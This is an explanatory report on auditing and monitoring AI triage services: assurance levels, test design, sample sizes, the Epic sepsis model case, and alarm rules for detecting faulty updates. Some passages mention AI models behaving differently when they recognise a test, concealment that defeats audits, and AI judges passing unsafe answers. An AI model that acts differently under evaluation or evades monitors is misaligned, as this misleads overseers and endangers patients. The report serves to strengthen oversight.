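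Some safeguards will make the shortage of auditors worse. A two-year cooling-off period excludes many of the people who know the technology best, and the threat of lawsuits like those against TÜV Rheinland may deter small firms. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Careless auditors could still be sued. A former employee of the developer could explain the system to the audit team but have no say in the team's conclusions.

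If the regulator still cannot find a qualified auditor, a new service should stay small enough to fall below the strictest tier until the regulator finds one.

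## Carrying out the audit

Once the regulator has assigned an auditor to a national triage service, the two agree what the audit will cover and how to judge the results. The auditor then obtains access to the system and its records, tests the system, examines the organisations that run it, writes an opinion and later checks that the organisations have fixed the problems. An error in an early step can spoil the later ones. For example, a test of 45,000 conversations reveals little about the service if it covers the wrong version of the software.

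### Fixing the scope and criteria

The scope lists the exact software, the people it serves and the organisations behind it. For the invented triage service, it would include the current release of the app, the AI model it uses, the filters around the model, the nurses who take over difficult cases and the fallback. Brundage and colleagues, whose method is for developers of frontier AI, warn that an audit can examine a company's most visible product and miss a riskier one. A triage developer might run one version in the app, another on the telephone line and a third for a region that asked for changes. If the audit leaves out a version, the report should identify it and explain why.

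Auditors also need to test the system's parts together. For example, a model can correctly recognise a heart attack while a separate booking program offers the patient an appointment days later. Auditors would miss this failure if they tested each program alone.

The auditor should write down the criteria before seeing any results, so that nobody can later pick a measure that favors the system. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes a test with preset limits, in which the system, PHA, met the limit for over-triage but failed the limits for under-triage. Without preset limits, a developer could have publicized only the over-triage result.

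The hardest criterion to set is what counts as an emergency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 50 clinicians rated 112 written cases on a four-level urgency scale. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. One analysis accepted either of two neighbouring levels when the clinicians had split between them. This is fair for borderline cases, but a generous rule makes any system look better, so the auditor has to set the rule in advance. For the invented service, three emergency doctors could judge each case by majority vote, without seeing the app's advice.

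### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence a reader can place in them, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level adds to the access required at the one below.

| Level | Access | Time and rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of the system, with safety filters on or off; company statements; a few interviews | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment |
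| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the system's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Several months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full, including their weights (the numbers that determine their answers); continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
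| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all the hardware; several separate audit teams; inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for the facts. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest. They describe the costs as very uncertain.

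#### When the model belongs to someone else

The method assumes that one company trains the model, builds the product and keeps the records. In a triage service built on another company's model, several organisations share this work and hold the records. The model's supplier holds the weights and training records. The triage developer holds the instructions it gives the model, the filters and the conversation logs. The operator knows how many nurses were on duty, and the hospitals know what happened to the patients.

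The auditor should therefore state a level for each organisation. For national triage, AAL-2 for the developer and operator and AAL-1 for the supplier would be realistic, because a large supplier has little reason to open its training records to one health service's auditor. The auditor can still measure the miss rate from outside, using real patients, so the lack of access matters less. Some parts of a frontier audit, such as testing whether the model can help with cyberattacks, have little bearing on triage, but the AALs don't cover hospital outcomes or fallback staff, so a triage audit has to add them.

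The auditor needs some things from the supplier, so the contract should fix the model version and require the supplier to give notice before any change and keep the old version available. To check that the live model is the audited one, the auditor can send the same few hundred questions to both and compare the patterns of answers. Brundage and colleagues include a similar technique in AAL-2. If the supplier has had its own audit, the triage auditor can use it for matters such as security, but a general audit would not have measured missed emergencies.

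Parts of AAL-3 are also achievable. It requires a multi-year engagement, continuous monitoring and payment from a source other than the audited company. An auditor with a four-year term, a permanent link to the logs and a levy-funded fee would meet all three requirements. Much of the remaining difficulty is accounting for every large training run, and a company that only builds on someone else's model has few or no such runs.

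#### Keeping the access secure

An audit can expose developers' trade secrets and patients' private information. Brundage and colleagues suggest using a "clean room", as companies do in mergers, where a few named people study confidential records in an isolated environment. The tests also need protection, so the developer should not be able to watch them or train the system on the auditor's questions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion rather than leave the subject out.

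### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the auditor expects the invented service to miss about 5% of emergencies and wants to measure the rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives the number of confirmed emergencies required:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

Only 4% of contacts are emergencies, so a random sample would have to include about 45,600 contacts. The service handles that many in less than a day, but the sample should span several months to cover nights, weekends and winter.

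| Aim (invented service) | Confirmed emergencies | Contacts to sample |
|---|---|---|
| National miss rate, within 2 points | 456 | 11,400 |
| National miss rate, within 1 point | 1,825 | 45,600 |
| Rate for a group forming 5% of callers, within 1 point, from a random national sample | 1,825 in the group | 912,000 |
| The same, sampling only that group | 1,825 in the group | 45,600 |

A random sample is an inefficient way to study small groups. If people who need an interpreter make up 5% of callers, and the same 4% of their contacts are emergencies, finding 1,825 emergencies among them would take 912,000 random contacts, or 18 days of the whole service's traffic. The auditor should oversample the group by drawing 45,600 contacts from it alone, and then reduce its weight when calculating the national figure.

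A perfect score can also mislead. If a system makes no errors in 3,000 cases, the result supports only an error rate below about 1 in 1,000. A system with exactly that rate would still make no errors in 3,000 cases about 5% of the time. The limit is looser for less common cases. Only about 120 of 3,000 ordinary contacts would be emergencies, and missing none of them supports only a miss rate below about 2.5%.

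The formula assumes separate patients, so asking many chatbots about the same few patients doesn't count as a large sample. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency answers, or 5.5%. If the answers had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would have been about 4% to 8%. But the answers came from 15 chatbots given the same 28 emergency cases. The researchers' interval allows for this and is wider, at 1.8% to 15.9%.

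#### Finding the emergencies

Identifying which contacts were emergencies takes the most time. At three minutes per conversation, a clinician would need 2,280 hours to read 45,600 of them. Starting from hospital records would be quicker. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) compared 98,946 calls to NHS 111, England's urgent care telephone line, with the callers' use of emergency departments and hospital beds over the next 24 hours. Human staff handled those calls with the help of decision software, but an auditor could link an AI service's conversations to hospital records in the same way.

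Hospital records undercount missed emergencies, because a patient whom an app has told to stay at home is less likely to reach a hospital. Suppose the records show every emergency that the invented service recognised but only half of those it missed. After the faulty update, the auditor would count 80 missed emergencies among 1,920 known ones, or 4.2%. The service would seem to be doing better than its normal 5%, when it really misses 8%.

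Patients also ignore advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 53% of the patients a tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of them probably didn't need to, but others may have. The auditor should therefore have clinicians phone a random sample of patients a few days later, including those the app sent to a pharmacist or told to rest, and should check death records.

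### The Epic Sepsis Model, 2021

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how far a developer's figure and an outsider's can differ even when both are calculated correctly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 27,697 patients who stayed at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. The study compared these scores with its own definition of sepsis, which combined the US government's surveillance criteria with a second definition based on diagnostic codes and physical signs. By that definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 stays.

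Epic's sepsis model scored 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Flagging a patient whom doctors had already identified could therefore count as a correct prediction. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, the model raised an alert in only 183 where the patient had not received timely antibiotics. A patient who triggered an alert had a 12% chance of having or developing sepsis during the stay.

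Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. An audit of triage could have the same problem if it counted as emergencies only the cases that the service's own nurses had escalated. It would then leave out the patients whom both the app and the nurses missed.

Studies at other hospitals confirmed the result, though their figures varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled data on 922,754 patients and found 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside results ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more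 sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. It scored 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version in the same systems. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were still false. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a threshold chosen at one hospital could be badly wrong at the next.

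On Epic's advice, the test that produced the better scores left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The researchers disclosed this, but a hospital that read only the headline figures would not know that the test excluded many of the fastest cases. The scores of 0.82 to 0.92 also count only one result per patient. When the researchers counted every prediction made during the stay, the score fell to between 0.72 and 0.83.

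Nobody was required to act on the Michigan study's findings, and four years later, in August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Independent tests of AI triage

Most recent tests of AI triage use vignettes, which are written descriptions of invented patients. *AI Triage in Primary Care* finds that none of 22 studies from an earlier review used real patient data from general practice. Controlled tests are useful for comparing systems, but the evidence is weakest in the setting where a national app would operate.

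The best-known test is Mount Sinai's study of ChatGPT Health, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). Two smaller tests each put questions to three chatbots. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covered respiratory symptoms, and *Large language models for late-life depression* covered depression in old age. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared two chatbots with NHS 111's online symptom checker, which follows fixed rules.

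| Test | Cases | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | 64 answers on 4 emergency vignettes | 51.6% |
| ChatGPT Health, textbook emergencies (same study) | 128 answers on 4 conditions | 0% |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatric emergencies | 415 answers on 28 vignettes | 5.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, high-risk respiratory cases | 50 answers each | 8%, 16% and 22% |
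| ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, late-life depression, all levels of urgency | 90 answers each | 10%, 15.6% and 22.2% |
| AI triage tools in primary care, three studies in the systematic review | 581, 126 and 877 cases | 2%, 11% and 17.2% |
| NHS 111 symptom checker, ChatGPT and Gemini | 5 emergency vignettes each | 1, 0 and 0 cases |

The rates are not comparable, partly because some are shares of emergencies and others are shares of all the cases tested. The invented service misses 5% of emergencies, but only 0.2% of its contacts are missed emergencies, so a developer could truthfully advertise either number. Definitions also differ, and the review suggests that its lowest figure may reflect a stricter one, which counted under-triage only if it could cause harm. None of the studies in the review reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. That is mildly reassuring, but with a few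 hundred cases in each study, a rare event would probably not have shown up.

The choice of cases can greatly change a test's result. ChatGPT Health recognised every stroke, severe allergic reaction, case of meningitis and torn aorta in the test. Its 33 errors came in cases where the urgency depended on how an illness was developing, and 28 of them involved asthma. In its explanations, it sometimes mentioned a warning sign and then discounted it. If the researchers had pooled all six conditions, the error rate would have been 33 out of 192, or 17%. That rate and the one they reported are both arithmetically correct, but neither estimates how often the system would make such errors with a normal mix of patients.

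Overall accuracy is even more sensitive to the mix of emergencies and other cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time, but half the vignettes were emergencies. A program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50% on that test. It would score 4% on the invented service's patients, while a program that sent nobody would score 96%.

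A good way to find faults is to change details that should not affect the advice. One of Mount Sinai's invented patients had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 trials without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. In borderline cases, adding that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. An auditor can run thousands of these paired tests without involving real patients.

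The wording of the question and the form of the answer also affect the results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues repeated the Mount Sinai cases and added their own asthma emergency, which they gave to five models. When the models could reply freely, all five advised emergency care in every trial. When they had to choose a letter from A to D, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency option in none of 25 trials and GPT-5.2 in 4, while two Claude models chose it every time. On the Mount Sinai emergencies, the effect was the opposite. The auditor therefore has to test the system in exactly the form that patients use.

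People make mistakes on the same tasks, so the auditor should also test the people who would take over if the system were paused. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage decisions for about 1,500 children with physicians' judgements. Nurses agreed with the physicians in 53.1% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%. These rates do not show who missed more emergencies, but an operator deciding whether to pause its system needs this kind of comparison, with the system and its human replacements tested on the same cases and scored the same way.

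Independence varies as well. Two of the psychiatric study's authors work for Microsoft AI, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings as part of its product development. This is no reason to reject the results, because the authors disclosed the arrangement and none of the 15 chatbots was Microsoft's. But the same ties would rule the authors out as auditors of a Microsoft triage product.

Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that real-world triage is the true test of such systems. An audit with access to live conversations and hospital outcomes could supply much of the evidence that the published studies lack.

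### Examining the organisation

The auditor has to study documents, interview staff and watch them work to learn whether the operator would notice a bad update or could cope with a pause, because a good test result does not show either. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a practical set of audit materials: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each role, a rubric for grading practices and a template for the report. They consulted six experts and tried the materials on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing allocation tool in a public agency, finding specific problems in both cases. The interviews include users and affected communities, whom technical audits often leave out, but the rubric would need additions for triage because neither tool was clinical.

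Interviews are most useful when the auditor can check them against records. AAL-2 includes reading release checklists, escalation logs and decision records to see how the company makes decisions in practice. The auditor of the invented service should find each occasion in the past year when a trigger value was reached, and trace who learned of it, when, and what they did. If none was reached, the auditor should ask whether the measurement was working.

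The auditor should then check four claims about pause readiness.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The logs show what happened | Thirty conversations chosen at random, traced from the first message to the final advice | Nobody can tell which software version gave the advice |
| The previous version is ready to return | The old version running in a copy of today's system, with test results | It no longer works with the current booking software |
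| Staff can stop the system | A live stop in a small area, at a time the auditor chooses | Staff have to ask who may order it, or some conversations never reach a nurse |
| The fallback has enough people | Rotas and payroll for 20 shifts chosen at random, including nights | The same nurses appear in another service's emergency plan |

The live stop provides the most persuasive evidence. In an area with 1% of the hypothetical service's traffic, it would affect about 21 contacts an hour, and extra nurses could stand by. The auditor would time each stage from the order to stop until the last patient reaches a human. The test would show whether the controls work, but only full pause drills can show whether staff could handle the national load.

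Version control needs particular attention in an audit. Returning to an earlier version can spread a fault, as it did when Knight Capital's staff removed new code from servers that were working correctly. A triage developer might also have no earlier version to return to. If a supplier withdraws the model behind last month's app, the developer cannot restore it from its own archive. The psychiatric study's researchers ran their tests in March 2026, but when they tried to repeat some failed trials in August, the service they had used to access the models no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4.

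### Writing the opinion and following it up

Brundage and colleagues want every report to set out its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The auditor's opinion should be specific enough that evidence could prove it wrong. For the invented service, the auditor might state that release 31 missed 5% of emergencies (95% confidence interval 4% to 6%) when adults used it through the app between January and April. The auditor might also state that the operator stopped the release within the required time in one area, and that the audit could not assess advice about young children.

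Financial auditors have established terms for less favourable results. They give a qualified opinion when they accept the accounts with a stated exception, an adverse opinion when they reject them, and a disclaimer when they could not get enough evidence to decide. Triage audits would benefit from the same distinctions, especially the disclaimer. An auditor who has seen too few confirmed emergencies to judge a service should be able to report that without implying that the service is safe or dangerous.

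The final record should include the developer's and operator's objections to the draft, with the auditor's replies. The terms of engagement should require the auditor to alert the operator and the regulator to any serious finding the same day, without waiting for the report. If the auditor of the invented service found the faulty update and spent 30 days drafting and checking the text first, the service would miss an additional 1,800 emergencies.

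Each recommendation then needs a named person responsible for it, a deadline and a retest. The auditor should retest with new cases, because a developer can easily correct the answers to the old ones without fixing the fault. If the deadline is missed, the regulator should be notified automatically. The hospitals that kept using the first Epic model had no such deadline.

### When an update voids the opinion

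For an opinion to lapse when its assumptions fail, it has to list them. Brundage and colleagues would have each certificate name the model version, the safety settings and the way people reach the system, along with the changes that require a new review. They admit that nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be. For a triage service, the following rules would be a reasonable start:

| Change | Effect on the opinion |
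|---|---|
| A new underlying model, or a new version of it | Lapses until the auditor has tested the whole system again |
| New instructions to the model, filter settings or answer format | Suspended until the new release passes a standard test |
| A new group of patients or a new channel, such as a telephone line | Still valid for the old uses but does not cover the new one |
| A visual change that cannot affect the questions or advice | Still valid; the developer records the change |
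| Loss of fallback staff or of the link to hospital data | The part on pause readiness lapses |

The asthma example suggests that a change in answer format can matter, though developers will want to treat it as trivial. One model answered correctly 25 times out of 25 in free replies, but never when it had to choose a letter. If an app replaces its written advice with four buttons, it needs the standard test even though the model is the same.

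The standard test has to be large enough to detect a dangerous change. It would need about 850 different emergency cases to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise in the invented service's miss rate from 5% to 8%. Once clinicians have written and checked the cases, running them takes little time, so even weekly releases could go through the test. The developer should not see the cases, and the auditor should replace some of them regularly.

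An improvement in overall accuracy is not enough to approve an update. In the psychiatric study, the newer Gemini Pro model was 25 percentage points more accurate overall than the older one, but its recognition rate for emergencies was 3.6 points lower. For Claude Sonnet, overall accuracy fell by 5.4 points while recognition of emergencies rose by 7.1. With only 28 emergency vignettes, 3.6 points is a single case, so the differences in emergency recognition may be due to chance, and the test is too small to justify approving an update for national use.

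An audit opinion can also go out of date even if the system isn't updated, because patients' habits change, a new illness spreads, or nurses leave. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change, with a thorough review of management once or twice a year, a review after each major release or serious incident, and continuous monitoring of what changes fastest.

### How a sound audit can still mislead

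An auditor can follow all these steps and still reach the wrong conclusion. The test copy of a system may differ from the live one in a filter setting or in how it distributes questions among several models. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and exam-style vignettes with tidy histories and exact laboratory values are easy to recognise. The auditor can reduce both risks by sending some test cases through the live app, written the way patients write. These cases need a marker that is hidden from the model but visible to the staff who act on the app's output, so that they don't send an ambulance for a test case.

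Rewriting cases to sound natural can introduce errors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had an AI model turn 60 vignettes into patients' own words and told it not to add or remove anything. A doctor checked the rewrites and found that 8 had changed the urgency or content, so the researchers replaced them. Without that check, they would have compared some of the models' answers with the wrong reference levels.

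The reference answers can be wrong too. In the same study, a doctor reviewed 15 difficult answers and gave a level of urgency within the official range for only 6 of them. Much of the apparent error by the models, or by the AI tools scoring them, was disagreement about the medicine. An auditor should publish how often the judges disagreed and recalculate the miss rate under the strictest and most lenient readings. If the invented service passes under one and fails under the other, the auditor should report both results and withhold a clean opinion.

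## Setting the thresholds for escalation and pause

An audit opinion covers a named release over a stated period. Between audits, the operator must notice trouble itself and decide in advance which measurements it will act on. Many hospitals do not take such measurements. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024. Most of the hospitals that monitored their tools did not check continuously for changes in the data.

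Existing research gives limited help in setting thresholds. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) screened 628 records and found 18 relevant studies, few of which followed a system in live use. The evidence was skewed towards radiology and rich countries, and there are almost no trials of monitoring itself. In Britain, the *Summary minutes* (2026) of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare record agreement that early-stage AI will need enhanced surveillance, but give no thresholds. A triage service will therefore have to set its thresholds mostly by arithmetic and by methods borrowed from other fields.

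### Early signals

Some signals arrive within minutes or days, before anyone knows what happened to the patients. One is a shift in input data, which means that the mix of patients or the information the system receives about them has changed. A heatwave, a new translation of the app or a broken link to medication lists could cause such a shift.

Such a shift does not show that the advice has become worse. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI models that read chest X-rays. In six trials, the researchers altered the models' internal representation of the images without changing any output. A monitor of that representation raised an alarm all six times, while a monitor of the outputs never did. Both models fell short of the researchers' quality bar, so the result is about monitors, not about safe X-ray reading. Data can also change without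 a visible fall in accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that tracking performance alone was a poor way to notice such changes, and that detecting them depended heavily on sample size.

Input monitoring would miss the hypothetical faulty update because the patients stay the same and only the software changes. The share of contacts that the system rates as emergencies is more informative. After the update, the service recognises 1,840 emergencies a day instead of 1,900. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 44, so a lasting drop of 60 would stand out within a week if demand were steady. Because demand varies, the operator can give the update to a random group of users first and compare them with everyone else on the same days.

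Staff override rates are hard to interpret. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde et al., 2023) reports on the use of DERM, an AI product that assesses photographs of skin lesions, at two NHS hospitals. A consultant dermatologist reviewed every case that DERM had marked for discharge and overturned between 36% and 49% of those decisions, depending on the hospital and software version. Doctors found 12 cancers among the 1,317 overturned cases, so the high override rate mostly reflected caution. A low rate can be more worrying, since reviewers may have stopped checking. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti et al., 2026) cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A sudden rise or fall in the override rate is a reason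 to investigate.

Complaints can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure, but the number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of errors. A patient whose stroke the app missed may be too ill to complain. Joyce and colleagues add that staff may fail to report an AI error, or blame something else, because they trust the tool too much or don't know it was involved. Duke Health, an American hospital group, has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form, so that a clinician who knows the tool joins the review.

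Patients who go to hospital despite reassurance are another early sign. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls to hospital records and found that 11% of patients advised to look after themselves or seek primary care went to an emergency department anyway. At that rate, the invented service's 48,000 daily non-emergency contacts would lead to about 5,300 such visits a day, with chance variation of about 70. Even if all 60 extra missed emergencies turned up at hospital, the increase would not stand out in one day's figures.

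A second AI model that grades every conversation can help operators find cases worth reading, but it can't replace clinicians' review of a random sample of the conversations it passed. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a constructed example in which such a judge agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 records and still passes all five unsafe ones. In a real evaluation they cite, of a system giving advice on children's care, AI judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

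### Outcomes, and the patients nobody checks

A missed emergency is confirmed when clinicians decide from records and follow-up that the patient needed emergency care. As in the audit, they judge without seeing the app's advice. The number of confirmed misses is the signal the operator needs most, but it arrives late and is usually too low.

The undercount is called verification bias. It arises when a test's result determines who gets the definitive check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive result get the check, the test seems to miss fewer cases than it does. Hospital records have this bias because patients told to stay at home are often missing from them.

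*Factors associated with undertriage in patients*, a study of a Japanese out-of-hours service, reports an under-triage rate of 1.3%. Operators sorted callers into five categories of urgency, and doctors visited those in the three most urgent. The rate is based on only two of those three groups and excludes everyone in the two least urgent categories, where the most serious errors might be.

Full follow-up can lead to a very different assessment. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* tracked which of 40,261 NHS 111 patients died or needed organ support within 30 days, whatever advice they had received. Of the 1,200 who did, the service had rated 310 as non-urgent or fit for self-care. Yet 98.7% of all patients given that advice avoided both outcomes, and that figure alone could have made the service look almost faultless. Deaths and organ support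 are hard to overlook, so counting them avoids most of the bias, but it takes weeks and leaves out less serious injuries.

The skin-cancer study led to a dispute over this problem. The second readers let about 2,000 of DERM's discharges stand. The main check on those patients was whether any had returned with cancer, and none had. Thomas and colleagues, who include the developer's staff, concluded that the evidence was strong enough to drop the second reading.

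In a commentary on the study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) noted that recorded cancers fell from 15.9% of cases to 8.0% at one hospital, and from 15.5% to 9.6% at the other, when the developer changed the software. The change could not have affected how many patients had cancer. They suspected that many later patients were still waiting for biopsies and had been counted as benign. The developer's team conceded in its *Response* that the criticism about missing outcomes was partly correct, but denied that it substantially undermined the results. The commentary's argument is stronger, at least on whether to drop the second reader. A triage service can avoid the same problem by grouping results by the date of contact and publishing how many outcomes are still outstanding.

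*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* concludes that statistical corrections for this bias fail when few misses are known. In the invented service, up to 48,000 people a day are told that they do not have an emergency, 100 of them wrongly. If staff followed up 1,000 of the 48,000 each day, they would expect to find two misses, and on about one day in eight they would find none. Each miss they found would add 48 to the estimated total, so the estimate would vary widely from day to day.

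The remedy is for the auditor to follow up a random sample every day, covering all kinds of advice. To confirm 200 emergencies a day, a tenth of the total, the service would have to follow up 5,000 people. At four minutes a call, that is about 330 hours a day, or 44 full shifts. Text messages could replace some of these calls, leaving staff to phone people who report getting worse or don't reply. Sentinel sites, which *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* borrows from disease surveillance, could also reduce the work. A few varied districts would follow up many more of their patients, though their results might not hold for the rest of the country.

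Good treatment can also distort the count. If the app spots an infection early and the hospital prevents sepsis, the app's warning may look like a false alarm in the record. El Arab and colleagues describe research in which a successful model seemed to deteriorate for this reason, and its developers could have done harm by retraining it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) offers a monitoring method that limits false alarms despite such effects, but the method assumes that outcomes are visible immediately.

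### A daily limit or a running total

Even when a rate is measured well, telling a fault from bad luck requires a rule. At the larger of the two hospitals, DERM's first version caught 133 of 140 melanomas, exactly its 95% target. The 95% confidence interval ran from 90% to 97.6%, so the true rate could have been well below the target.

Suppose clinicians at the invented service confirm 200 emergencies a day from the random sample. They would expect 10 misses on a normal day and 16 after the faulty update. The simplest rule is a daily limit, with an alarm on any day that has 20 or more misses. The chance of an alarm on a normal day is 0.27%, which gives a false alarm every 375 days on average. After the update the chance is 17.9%, so the average wait is 5.6 days. Because each day is counted separately, a week of days with 17, 18 or 19 misses would not trigger an alarm, even though it would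 be very unlikely in a healthy service.

A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total instead. Each case adds a score that depends on how much likelier the result is at a miss rate of 8% than at 5%:

- a miss adds ln(0.08 ÷ 0.05) = 0.470
- a correct call adds ln(0.92 ÷ 0.95) = −0.032

The total never falls below zero, so a long good period cannot hide a later fault. On a normal day the scores add up to about −1.4, which keeps the total near zero. After the update they add up to about +1.6 a day, and the total climbs until it reaches the alarm level, which is 5 in this example.

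| Rule (invented service, 200 confirmed emergencies a day) | Average delay in detecting a rise to 8% | Average time between false alarms | Additional missed emergencies during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more misses in a day | 5.6 days | 375 days | 340 |
| Running total reaches 5 | 3.1 days | About 120 days | 190 |
| Running total reaches 6.1 | 3.8 days | About 375 days | 230 |

The chart's delays assume that its running total starts at zero and that staff see an alarm at the end of the day. At level 5, the chart is faster than the daily limit but gives three times as many false alarms, so the comparison favors it unfairly. In the last row, where false alarms are equally rare for both methods, the chart still finds the fault almost two days sooner.

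*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used the same kind of chart on the share of cancers an AI system caught, and reports few false alarms and short delays. The chart here, though, is tuned to a rise to 8%, and would take about 16 days to detect a rise to 6%. A fault confined to a small group of patients might never show up in the national total. Separate charts for each group would help, but ten independent charts at level 5 would together give a false alarm about every 12 days. A harsh winter could also raise the miss rate by bringing in more difficult cases. Surgeons have long used a risk-adjusted version of the chart to account for this, with each patient's score depending on how difficult the case was.

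Sample size matters more than these refinements. If clinicians confirmed only 50 emergencies a day, the follow-up would cost a quarter as much, but the chart would take about 11 days to detect the update. By then the service would have missed about 470 more emergencies than with the full sample.

### The cost of waiting for outcomes

The delays so far are counted from the arrival of the first results. If clinicians wait seven days after each contact before deciding whether it was a missed emergency, the faulty update causes 420 additional missed emergencies before any evidence of it reaches the chart. With the wait included, the chart at level 5 raises the alarm after about ten days and the daily limit after about twelve and a half, a difference of about 150 additional missed emergencies.

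An operator should therefore work on getting data faster before refining the statistics. Sexton and colleagues used a 24-hour window for NHS 111 calls. Suppose that hospital records show half of the invented service's missed emergencies within a day. A chart tuned to these provisional results would include fewer missed emergencies, so it would take about five days to raise the alarm instead of three. But it would start six days earlier, so the operator would learn of the fault after roughly six days instead of ten. The operator would still need the full seven-day results to correct the provisional figures and find the patients who stayed at home.

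### Why the rules for clinical trials do not fit

Medicine already has a method for stopping a trial that may be harming people. A large clinical trial usually has a data monitoring board, a small group of independent doctors and statisticians who look at the results while the trial is running. The researchers usually can't see these results. The board can recommend that the sponsor stop the trial if the treatment is harmful or clearly beneficial, or if the trial can no longer give a useful answer.

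Testing the data repeatedly increases the risk of being misled by chance. If a board tested the data five times at the usual 5% level, a treatment with no effect would have about a 14% chance of appearing to help or harm at least once. In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a remedy that many trials still use, which sets a very high threshold at first and lowers it as data accumulate. With five equally spaced tests, the difference between the groups must exceed 4.56 standard errors at the first test, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04. This keeps the risk of a false alarm over the whole trial at 5%.

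That calculation depends on knowing when the last look will be, and monitoring of a triage service has no set end. A rule could in principle spread a 5% risk of a false alarm over an unlimited future, but it would have to become less and less sensitive to faults that begin late. An operator does better to choose how often it can tolerate a false alarm, such as once in 120 days.

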